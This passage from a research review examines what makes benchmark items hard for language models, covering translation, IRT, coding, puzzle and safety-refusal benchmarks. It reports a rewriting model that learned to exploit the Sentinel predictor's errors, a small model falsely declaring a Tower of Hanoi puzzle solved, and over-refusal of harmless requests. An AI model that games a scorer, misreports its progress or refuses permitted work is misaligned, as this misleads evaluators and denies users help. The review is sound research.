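Sentinel's selection achieved 56 percent of the oracle's drop in score, which suggests a correlation of very roughly 0.56 with the true averages. Sentinel's expected correlation with length is then 0.22 / 0.56, or about 0.39. The actual correlation is 0.66, so Sentinel probably overrates the difficulty of many long texts. The other methods have the same bias, with length correlations of 0.61 for a language model's ratings and 0.63 for the trial translations.

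Old training data may be one cause. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, note that long inputs were a major problem for translation systems a decade ago and that systems based on large language models have partly solved it. A predictor that learned from the older systems' failures would still rate long inputs as difficult.

Sentinel can also pick out hard texts that no simple count would flag. It ranked "City get a nice easy draw at home" among the hardest English texts, although the sentence has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 2.3. "City" is presumably a football club, and "draw" refers to the choice of its next opponent, not to a tied match.

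The predictor's weaknesses matter more when someone writes texts to score highly on it. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English texts so they were harder to translate. They rewarded one version of the model for raising Sentinel's difficulty estimate and another for lowering the automatic quality scores of actual translations into Italian by two systems.

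| | Original texts | Rewritten to look hard to Sentinel | Rewritten to lower translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel score (lower means harder) | −1.56 | −2.01 | −1.95 |
| Automatic quality score | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| RIX readability index (higher means harder to read) | 3.51 | 21.60 | 2.53 |

RIX is the number of long words per sentence. In the first version it rose sixfold while the texts became only 6 percent longer, so the model must have learned to write very long sentences. Sentinel rated these texts as much harder, but their translations scored slightly better than those of the originals. The second version made the texts easier to read and much harder to translate. The model was trained to lower the translation quality score, so that score needs an independent check, which Zogaj and colleagues provided. Ten native German speakers rated translations into German, which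 was not used in training. Translations of the rewritten texts averaged 41 out of 100, compared with 57 for the originals.

Sentinel gave the two sets of rewritten texts similar scores. It correctly rated one set as harder than the originals, but rated the other as even harder, although those texts were no harder than the originals.

Zouhar and colleagues test items on translation systems instead of predicting their difficulty. Contributors to their benchmark write an item, ten systems translate it, and the item qualifies only if at least eight of them fail and a human translation passes. One such item is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Leading systems use a feminine Czech word for "nurses", although the nurses must be men. The sentence is short and its words are common, so neither length nor word rarity would identify it as difficult. But this method requires answers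 to every candidate item, and the items it selects may be less difficult for other systems.

### Predicting item response theory difficulty

For tests with right and wrong answers, a predictor can be trained on IRT difficulties. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 172 language models to 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. The datasets include arithmetic, law and medicine, as well as safety tests on social bias and harmful requests. They used Llama 3 to convert each question, together with a short description of its dataset, into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the question's Rasch difficulty from these numbers.

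They measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. When they estimated difficulties from answers, as is usual, the Rasch model had an average AUC of 0.83 on answers left out of the fit. When they instead predicted the difficulties of new questions from the text, the results for each dataset were close to those from the usual method.

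This is good evidence that predicted difficulties can help estimate a model's ability. It is weaker evidence of how well they rank questions within a dataset, because AUC also reflects differences between models. Even if every question had the same predicted difficulty, strong models would answer more questions correctly than weak ones, and the AUC would be above 0.5.

Truong and colleagues suggest that a question may be hard for language models if they saw little similar text in training, which resembles the case for perplexity. They left this explanation for later studies to test. The near-zero correlations between surprisal and accuracy in reading comprehension count against a simple version of it, although surprisal was measured on the passages, not the questions.

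Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty. On average, the predicted difficulty of its questions was within 0.15 of the request. But the same predictor supplied the training reward and the final check, so the generator may have learned to exploit the predictor's errors, as the rewriting model did with Sentinel. In a test on harmful requests, they had 35 models respond to generated questions. For eight held-out models, abilities estimated from the original and generated questions correlated at 0.81. The generated questions therefore measure something similar to the originals, but the correlation doesn't show that each one is as hard as requested.

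### Coding tasks and what surrounds them

Ge and colleagues applied the method to benchmarks for coding agents, where the written instructions are only part of a task. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task on criteria such as the complexity of the required fix and the ease of checking it. They also gave it the reference solution and the tests that determine whether an agent has succeeded. A second model, GPT-5.4, explored the repository, the existing code that the agent has to work on. Ge and colleagues then fitted a linear formula to predict IRT difficulty from the ratings, and tested it on tasks left out of the fit.

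| Benchmark | No information about the task | Task statement only | Statement, repository, tests and solution | Difficulty estimated from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

The figures are AUCs. The first column is well above 0.5 because its predictions use each agent's average success rate. On three of the benchmarks, using the task statement closes 24 to 30 percent of the gap between the first column and the last. On GSO it doesn't help. With all the information, the predictor closes 28 to 56 percent of the gap.

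Ge and colleagues added each kind of information separately and found that the source of the improvement differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests made the largest difference, raising the AUC from 0.797 to 0.833. On GSO, the reference solution raised it from 0.728 to 0.774. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, no addition to the task statement improved the AUC much, perhaps because the instructions there describe more of the work.

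An item's wording may reveal little about its difficulty because the same text can describe an easy task or a hard one. Suppose two software projects receive identical bug reports that the program crashes when it opens an empty file. One project needs only a single extra check, but in the other, a dozen functions assume that the file has content, and the tests cover all of them. Every surface measure of the two reports is the same. The time a programmer takes to fix each bug would differ, but it can't be measured until someone has done the work.

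GSO is an extreme case. To succeed at a task, an agent must speed up a program to at least 95 percent of the speed of an expert's version. The difficulty therefore depends on how good the expert's solution was, which may not be clear from the instructions.

Ge and colleagues caution that their results don't establish what causes the difficulty. Seeing the solution may only help the rating model recognise difficulty that was already apparent from the statement. They think it more likely that the code and tests create difficulty of their own, because many of the criteria concern properties that the statement doesn't describe. Still, a criterion can predict failure without correctly explaining it.

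These predictors use more than the instructions, but they are still practical because a benchmark's designers need tests to grade the tasks and often have a reference solution. The designers can therefore estimate difficulty before paying for any agent runs.

### What calibration adds

The trained predictors could also be called text statistics. Sentinel computes a number from the source text alone, and an embedding of a question presumably reflects its length and vocabulary, among many other things. But their developers calibrated them on answers to the kind of item they are meant to rank, whereas Kincaid and colleagues calibrated their readability formula on answers from sailors doing a different task.

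Calibrating a single count, such as length, does little to improve a difficulty ranking, because multiplying length by any positive weight leaves the items in the same order. Calibration can only determine whether longer items should rank as harder or easier. This is still useful, because longer answers went with harder items in the mathematics dataset that Kordi and colleagues studied and with easier ones in MMLU-Pro. Learning how to combine many features improves the ranking more.

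A predictor may be less accurate in a domain it wasn't trained on. When Ge and colleagues trained their predictor on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, the AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO. It had been 0.743 and 0.778 with the same kind of ratings and training tasks from the same benchmark. Part of the drop may be due to the estimates of the agents' abilities, which also came from the other benchmarks. Ge and colleagues recommend treating such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

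New models create a different problem because they can change which items are hardest. This happens when they overcome one kind of problem and not another, as may have happened with long texts in translation. If they improved equally at everything, the items would keep their order of difficulty and an old predictor would still rank them correctly. Proietti and colleagues found that Sentinel's estimates matched the results of Gemini 1.5 Pro less well than those of most other systems, although this may be chance. The models studied by Truong and colleagues date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures may be a poor guide to what is hard for the models of late 2026.

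A small trial can test whether an old predictor still works. The builder has several current models attempt 100 randomly chosen items and correlates the predicted difficulties with the solve rates. With 100 items, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.1, so the trial can distinguish a useless predictor from one with a true correlation of 0.5, but not from one with a true correlation of 0.1.

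## Experiments that change the wording or the task

A predictor can rank items well by difficulty without showing what makes them hard. Length, for example, may predict failure only because longer questions cover harder topics. Editing the items can separate the effects of length and topic. If solvers fail clearly more often after 50 words are added to a question about fractions, something in the edit is the cause, because the topic hasn't changed. Comparing each item with its own edited version also holds the item's source constant, whereas source differed between the long and short questions in the medical hard subset.

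Experimenters edit items in two ways. Some change the wording but keep the task, for example by translating a question or adding irrelevant sentences. If accuracy falls, the wording itself matters. Others change the task but barely change the wording. "Add up the primes below 10" takes a few seconds by hand and "Add up the primes below 10,000" takes days, though the two instructions differ only in the number. Both methods require the edit to change only what the experimenter intended. That is hard to guarantee, because even one alarming word can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer.

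### Explanations tested by editing

In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) collected explanations of difficulty, then tested them by editing the questions. They used school arithmetic from GSM8K, six logic tasks from BBH, and Winogrande, in which the solver works out what a blank in a sentence refers to. They estimated each question's Rasch difficulty from the answers of 5,000 models (3,811 for BBH). They then showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of hard and easy questions, with their difficulties and reference answers, and asked it what distinguished them. A second model judged which explanations applied to which questions, and the researchers used regression to select the explanations that best predicted difficulty.

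| Benchmark | Explanation | Share of test questions | Average extra difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Intermediate results feed later calculations | 51.0% | 1.50 |
| GSM8K | The solver must derive a rate, ratio or percentage | 9.0% | 2.04 |
| GSM8K | The reference answer contains an error | 1.0% | 3.70 |
| BBH | The solver must put at least five entities in order | 23.6% | 1.43 |
| BBH | The answer depends on the full ordering | 16.8% | 1.35 |
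| Winogrande | The solver must supply an unstated step in a chain of causes | 26.4% | 0.92 |

The last column is in units of the difficulty parameter b. A model with a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly would have an 18 percent chance on one that is 1.5 units harder.

Cui and colleagues point out that most of the leading explanations concern what the solver has to do, not surface features such as length. But this is weak evidence that length doesn't predict difficulty. They asked Gemini for properties that plausibly make a question harder to answer, so it might not have proposed length even if length predicted difficulty well. Some of the explanations also describe properties that are more common in longer texts. For example, the ordering puzzles in BBH come in versions with three, five and seven objects, and each extra object requires more clues. This may partly explain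 why Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between question length and difficulty in BBH.

The questions with flawed reference answers look by far the hardest. A model with a 50 percent chance of answering each of the other questions correctly would be marked correct on only about 2 percent of the flawed ones. The flawed questions make up 1 percent of the 200-question GSM8K test set, which is just two questions, so the exact size of the effect means little. But a benchmark builder who picks the hardest 1 percent of GSM8K by measured difficulty could easily end up with questions whose reference answers are wrong.

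The explanations predicted the difficulty of new questions about as well as language models trained for the purpose. They accounted for 37 percent of the variation in difficulty in GSM8K, 58 percent in BBH and 9 percent in Winogrande. RoBERTa, a small language model that Cui and colleagues trained on the question and answer texts, accounted for 36, 65 and 0 percent. Adding the explanations to RoBERTa raised its figure for GSM8K from 36 to 47 percent, so each accounted for some variation that the other did not. People also find Winogrande hard to judge. When human annotators said which of two questions was harder, they agreed with the measured difficulties for 73 percent of the pairs, which would correspond to about 45 percent of the variation.

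For the editing experiment, Cui and colleagues took a small random sample of GSM8K and BBH questions. A language model added or removed one of the proposed properties, and two models then solved each new version from scratch and checked the change. Running thousands of models again would have cost too much, so they used 17 models for GSM8K and 16 for BBH, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and measured accuracy instead of IRT difficulty.

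| Edit | Edited versions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, meant to be harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% | −15.3 |
| GSM8K, meant to be easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | +32.2 |
| BBH, meant to be harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | −23.9 |
| BBH, meant to be easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | +28.5 |

Average accuracy moved in the expected direction for 71 percent of the GSM8K edits meant to make a question harder and 92 percent of those meant to make it easier. For BBH, the figures were 78 and 86 percent. All but a few of the models followed the same pattern, and the three that improved on the "harder" versions had scored below 15 percent on the originals.

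Cui and colleagues ran the edited questions themselves but took the accuracies for the original questions from old evaluation runs, so a difference in prompts or scoring could have shifted the results. Such a difference would probably have shifted all of them in the same direction, whereas the edits moved accuracy both up and down. The direction of the effects is therefore solid, but their exact size is uncertain. For example, if the new setup raised accuracy on GSM8K by 8 points, the true effects would be about −23 and +24 points.

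The edits also changed the length of the questions. In one question, a shopper buys three kinds of clothing, and the harder version adds "and 3 shirts" and their price. This lengthens the question from 45 words to 51 and requires one more multiplication and addition. Another edit reduces the number of dogs from four to three and removes the seven-word sentence about the third dog. An evaluator with only the word counts might conclude that longer questions are harder. Separating the effect of length from that of calculation would need a third version with six extra words but no extra calculation. Padding experiments make this comparison, though on other questions and models.

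### The same medical questions in Swedish

Translation replaces nearly every word of a question. Molavi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate their medical questions into Swedish, keeping the options, their order and the correct answer. Swedish text is also much rarer than English in the training data of many models. It makes up 0.15 percent of the documents used to train Llama 2, compared with 89.7 percent for English.

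Every model did worse in Swedish, but by how much depended on whether it reasoned before answering:

| Open model | Loss when answering directly (points) | Loss with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | no reasoning mode |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.0 | no reasoning mode |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.7 | 1.3 |
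| Gemma-4-31B | 3.0 | 0.8 |

For the six models with both modes, the average loss fell from 6.2 points to 1.7, probably because most of them translate the question back into English. Five of the six began reasoning in English on at least 99.9 percent of the Swedish questions, mostly by restating the question. The sixth, Qwen3.8-27B, reasoned in Swedish and had the largest remaining loss. But its loss was close to the others' on the questions for which it gave valid answers in both languages, so the language of its reasoning may not be the cause.

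Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the losses. Molavi and colleagues had several models look for errors in the Swedish text, and set aside the questions with unresolved errors. The larger open models lost 3.4 points both on questions with no detected errors and on those set aside.

Without reasoning, the models scored an average of 10.0 points lower in Swedish on the clinical cases of MedBullets, but 0.3 points higher on PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe answer based on a research abstract. Molavi and colleagues suggest that PubMedQA depends more on reading the abstract than on medical terms. If so, the models have more difficulty linking Swedish terms to the relevant medical knowledge than reading Swedish prose.

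Even the largest loss in the table, 12.4 points, is small next to the gap of about 40 points between the hard subset and the other questions in English. Training also eliminated a small model's disadvantage in Swedish but barely helped it on the hard questions. Molavi and colleagues trained the model, which has 1.2 billion parameters, on worked solutions to other medical questions in both languages. It had been 13.8 points worse in Swedish than in English and ended up 1.5 points better. On the ordinary Swedish questions, its accuracy rose from 23.7 to 54.8 percent, but on the hard ones it only rose from 21.3 to 21.9 percent, close to guessing.

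### Padding, red herrings and typos

Adding irrelevant text is the most direct way to test whether length affects difficulty. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, padded reasoning questions to various lengths and found that accuracy dropped at lengths far below the models' maximum. Later results show that the effect depends on the content and amount of the added text.

Short filler does little harm. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), models stayed close to their normal accuracy at every level of filler tested. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) compares edits to irrelevant text with edits to evidence. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing a distracting paragraph changed the probability that a model gave to the supported answer by less than 0.015 on average, whereas removing a supporting sentence or paragraph lowered it by 0.29 to 0.61. This difference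 is large for edits that add or remove similar amounts of text, although an average near zero could hide larger changes that cancel out. These results suggest that the six extra words about shirts would hardly matter if they only added reading, so most of the 15-point drop that Cui and colleagues found on GSM8K probably came from the extra work.

Long padding is more harmful, partly because it shortens models' reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of distraction may be enough to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18 percent on average, and that longer inputs shortened it by 50 percent. The paper also tested 30 competition problems 50 times each, with and without a long irrelevant input. Most of the lost accuracy was on problems that were medium or hard without the padding, presumably because a model can solve easy problems with less reasoning.

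Performance drops most when the added text could be mistaken for part of the problem. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added 1 to 15 pieces of irrelevant context to math word problems. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with correct steps fell from 43 to 19 percent for Grok-3-Beta and from 26 to 2 percent for GPT-4.1. The accuracy of final answers fell less. Errors rose more steeply for problems with more steps.

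Added text of this kind partly changes the task. The calculation is the same, but the solver also has to decide which statements to use, and this is a considerable part of the work when 15 of them are irrelevant. One can't tell from a word count whether added text has this effect or is harmless filler.

Reasoning protected models against Swedish, but it doesn't always protect them against such text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Models that reason by default scored higher overall but lost as much accuracy to the red herring as models with no reasoning mode. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), the benefit of reasoning stayed about the same when the added information was irrelevant but nearly disappeared when it was misleading. Two misleading passages together lowered the accuracy of the two reasoning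 models by 19 and 21 points. A model can translate a Swedish question back into English without losing anything, but reasoning about a false hint may only take it further from the correct answer.

Irrelevant text can even accompany better results. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), models that saw added persona descriptions during both training and testing scored roughly 15 points higher than models that saw them only in training, and even explicitly irrelevant personas helped. Length alone can't explain such a gain.

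Unlike filler, typos barely change the length of a text but make it much less predictable. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, average accuracy was 74 percent on clean prompts and below 40 percent with the heaviest typing errors. Accuracy fell most on GSM8K, from 62 percent with light keyboard errors to 19 percent with heavy ones, and much less on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The paper's explanation is that a model can sometimes recover the damaged information from elsewhere in the prompt. A passage often repeats its main point, but an arithmetic problem like those in GSM8K usually gives each quantity once. Typos would probably raise perplexity for both kinds of question, even though they reduce accuracy much more on the arithmetic problems.

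### Likely and unlikely answers

The probability of the answer, as well as that of the question, can affect accuracy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models learn by predicting the next word, they should produce likely text more accurately, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this with simple mechanical tasks, such as having GPT-4 decode sentences in which every letter had been moved 13 places in the alphabet. They used an earlier language model, GPT-2, to measure the probabilities of the sentences, so that they could vary the probability of the answer while keeping that of the coded question about the same.

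| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy, likely answer | Accuracy, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-place cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The procedure is the same in both columns. The errors also show that the cause is GPT-4's tendency to produce likely words. McCoy and colleagues created sentences by replacing one word with an unlikely one that looked similar, and GPT-4 gave the original word more often than the correct one. For example, when the correct decoding was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own".

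*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when it was 29. Based on length alone, the 29-letter list should be slightly easier, but the number 30 is more common in ordinary text.

The probability of the question mattered much less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the 13-place cipher, its accuracy was 21 percent for likely sentences and 11 percent for unlikely ones. In word reversal, Pig Latin and acronyms, the effect was not statistically significant, and in counting its direction varied. Encoding and decoding are the same operation in this cipher, because moving a letter 13 places forward or backward in a 26-letter alphabet gives the same result. Yet for likely sentences, GPT-4's accuracy was 51 percent when decoding, where the odd-looking text was in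 the question, and only 21 percent when encoding, where it had to write such text itself.

In a test of factual recall, GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 percent of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23 percent of the least mentioned. A rare name in the question is a sign that the training data contained little about the person, so the name's rarity could be a good guide to difficulty in tests of such facts. For mechanical tasks, the perplexity of the answer would be a better guide, but it isn't a surface text statistic.

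How common the task is also matters. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it was right 33 percent of the time. When they asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which a person would find about equally hard, it was never right. It was right 76 percent of the time when joining the first letters of seven words, but only 3 percent when joining the second letters. Its accuracy was similar for sorting numbers in ascending order (82 percent) and descending order (80 percent), which web texts mention about equally often.

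McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did far better on the rare tasks, with 99.9 percent accuracy on second-letter acronyms. But the probability of the answer still had a large effect. Accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. The model also used more tokens to reach unlikely answers, and far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right. Differences in difficulty can therefore still appear in token use when they no longer appear in accuracy. Making sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i" brought back the gap in accuracy between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order.

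*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. With a 12-place cipher, GPT-4o got 36 percent of natural texts and 20 percent of random ones exactly right. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a model that can write and run a short program would avoid the problem. The experiments show that the probability of an answer can cause errors, but not how large the effect is in current models.

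### Long solutions and impossible crossings

Solution length seems a more promising guide to difficulty than question length, and it was central to a dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could change without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Going from seven disks to eight hardly changes the wording but raises the minimum number of moves from 127 to 255.

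The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved puzzles with five disks almost perfectly and began to fail at around eight. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also spent fewer tokens on reasoning, although most were well below their token limits. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that current methods might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

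The failure with a given procedure suggests that the models' main difficulty was in carrying out the moves, not in finding the method. A small error rate is enough to cause a collapse. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing the puzzle is p raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
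|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Success drops sharply even though no move is harder than any other. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in GPT-5 and other models on repetitive tasks such as replacing letters. The whole output was usually correct up to a certain length and seldom correct beyond it. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results of Shojaee and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so its error rate per move seems to have risen with the number of disks.

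Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out puzzles with 13 disks or more. Models also sometimes stopped early and wrote that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

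The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, because the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. The programs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may have seen the program many times. Writing it shows that a model knows the method, but Shojaee and colleagues had already made that knowledge irrelevant by supplying the procedure. The success with programs still shows that the difficulty depends on the form of the answer, even when the puzzle is the same.

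In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output explanation more directly by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, restarting from the current position, so that no single answer was long. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer does not fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model working together began to fail at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking the rules.

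*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one such failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without reasoning, made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then an illegal one. It continued and reported the puzzle solved at move 63, the number of moves needed for six disks.

The second puzzle in the dispute was river crossing. Several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31. Solution length therefore did not predict which of these puzzles was harder for the model. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of river crossing with larger numbers of pairs, and they caution against comparing different puzzles by computational complexity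 alone.

"The Illusion of Thinking" included impossible river-crossing puzzles in its tests. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three people, so every model was bound to score zero on those puzzles. Like a wrong answer key, this error makes an item look infinitely hard. The impossible puzzle with six pairs differs in wording from the solvable one with five by a single number.

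When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, the number of pairs predicted difficulty poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, and it also used the most tokens on these.

Scarce training data would not explain this result, because examples with 100 pairs are surely rarer on the web than examples with five. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the hard versions have very few possible solutions. In a four-seat boat, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Every actor is then always with their own agent, and the same routine takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. A three-seat boat cannot hold two pairs, so the solver has to search for a sequence that keeps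 every actor safe.

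## Refusal tests: alarming wording and measured difficulty

Many safety tests score whether a model answers or declines a request, whereas arithmetic problems and river-crossing puzzles test whether it can work out an answer. Some of the requests are harmful, and the model should decline them. Others are harmless but resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill the weeds between my paving stones?", and the model should answer them. Researchers call declining these harmless requests over-refusal.

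Refusing takes no skill, since a program that replied "I can't help with that" to everything would pass every item with a harmful request, though it would fail every item with a harmless one. IRT studies of safety benchmarks mostly use the two-parameter model and count the desired response as correct. A hard item is therefore one that even models with high overall scores get wrong, and it doesn't necessarily require more knowledge or reasoning than an easy one.

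A model's knowledge can make an item harder to pass. A model that never memorised a song can't reproduce its lyrics, so it passes a copyright item whether or not it would have complied. The effect is stronger in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. If an IRT analysis counts correct answers as unsafe, the questions that most models answer correctly will have the highest difficulty.

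### One scale or several

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, June 2026) fitted the two-parameter item response model to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 AI models for each. The estimated abilities ranked the AI models almost exactly as their raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The abilities differed more from the raw scores at the top of the scale. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 AI models scored above 95 percent, yet the abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

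This separation comes partly from the change of scale. Scores of 95.7 and 99.9 percent look close, but on 1,000 items they mean 43 failures and one. The log-odds of the two scores, log(p / (1 − p)), are 3.1 and 6.9, so converting the scores to log-odds shows a large gap even without IRT. Among the highest-scoring models, the differences also depend on a handful of items, and a model with one failure may differ from a model with three only by luck.

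IRT is more useful when evaluators want a shorter test. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 items, but six items chosen to suit each model gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the full set, compared with 0.73 for six random items. The procedure selects items with high discrimination and a difficulty near the model's ability, so it needs both parameters for every item. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that these parameters depend on which models were tested and are not intrinsic to the items.

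They also suspected that safety might not be a single trait. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested this in August with eight benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). They fitted each benchmark separately, which gave every model up to eight ability estimates. For the 134 models with complete scores, they used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between these estimates. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three 77 percent.

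The three factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which consist of harmful requests, measure strictness, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, so stricter models tend to score lower on it. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that declines more harmful requests than other models therefore usually also declines more harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

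Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the existence of at least two factors firmly established. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because its two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight that score responses by searching for set phrases.

The negative correlation matters for anyone who wants to order items by difficulty. Consider two invented models:

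| | Harmful requests passed (declined) | Harmless requests passed (answered) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 95% | 40% |
| Lenient model | 60% | 95% |

The harmless requests are harder for the strict model and the harmful ones are harder for the lenient model, so no text statistic can order the items correctly by difficulty for both. The same problem arises with translation systems when the texts that are hard for one system differ from those that are hard for another.

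If alarming words make models more likely to refuse, they make a test item easier to pass when the request is harmful and harder to pass when it is harmless. A count of these words would then have to predict low difficulty in HarmBench and high difficulty in OR-Bench-Hard, but the count doesn't indicate whether a request is actually harmful.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that even HarmBench doesn't fit a single scale, although using only harmful requests might avoid both problems. They used results from HELM Safety, a public Stanford leaderboard. Three of its four datasets that might measure the refusal of harmful requests were almost saturated, with average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent. The fourth was HarmBench, which had results for 81 models on 398 usable items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100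 requests for copyrighted text.

They fitted several IRT models to 80 percent of the answers and used them to predict the rest. They compared the models by log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and assigning every outcome a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back to a typical probability.

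| IRT model for HarmBench | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter model | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, one-parameter model | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a guessing rate added | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities (direct, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities (one per type of harm) | 0.255 | 77% |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the evidence for several abilities. The two-parameter model can reproduce any one-parameter fit by setting all discriminations equal, so it should fit the training answers at least as well. But the fit statistics that Stewart and colleagues report imply that it fitted them worse, which suggests that the fitting program did not find the best solution. Comparing 0.322 with 0.258 is fairer, and three abilities still did better in all five splits of the data.

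Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the copyright items. Without them, a two-parameter model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.293, and a model with separate abilities for direct and contextual requests had 0.278. The estimated abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while the estimated ability for copyright requests correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised, not on whether it judges the request harmful.

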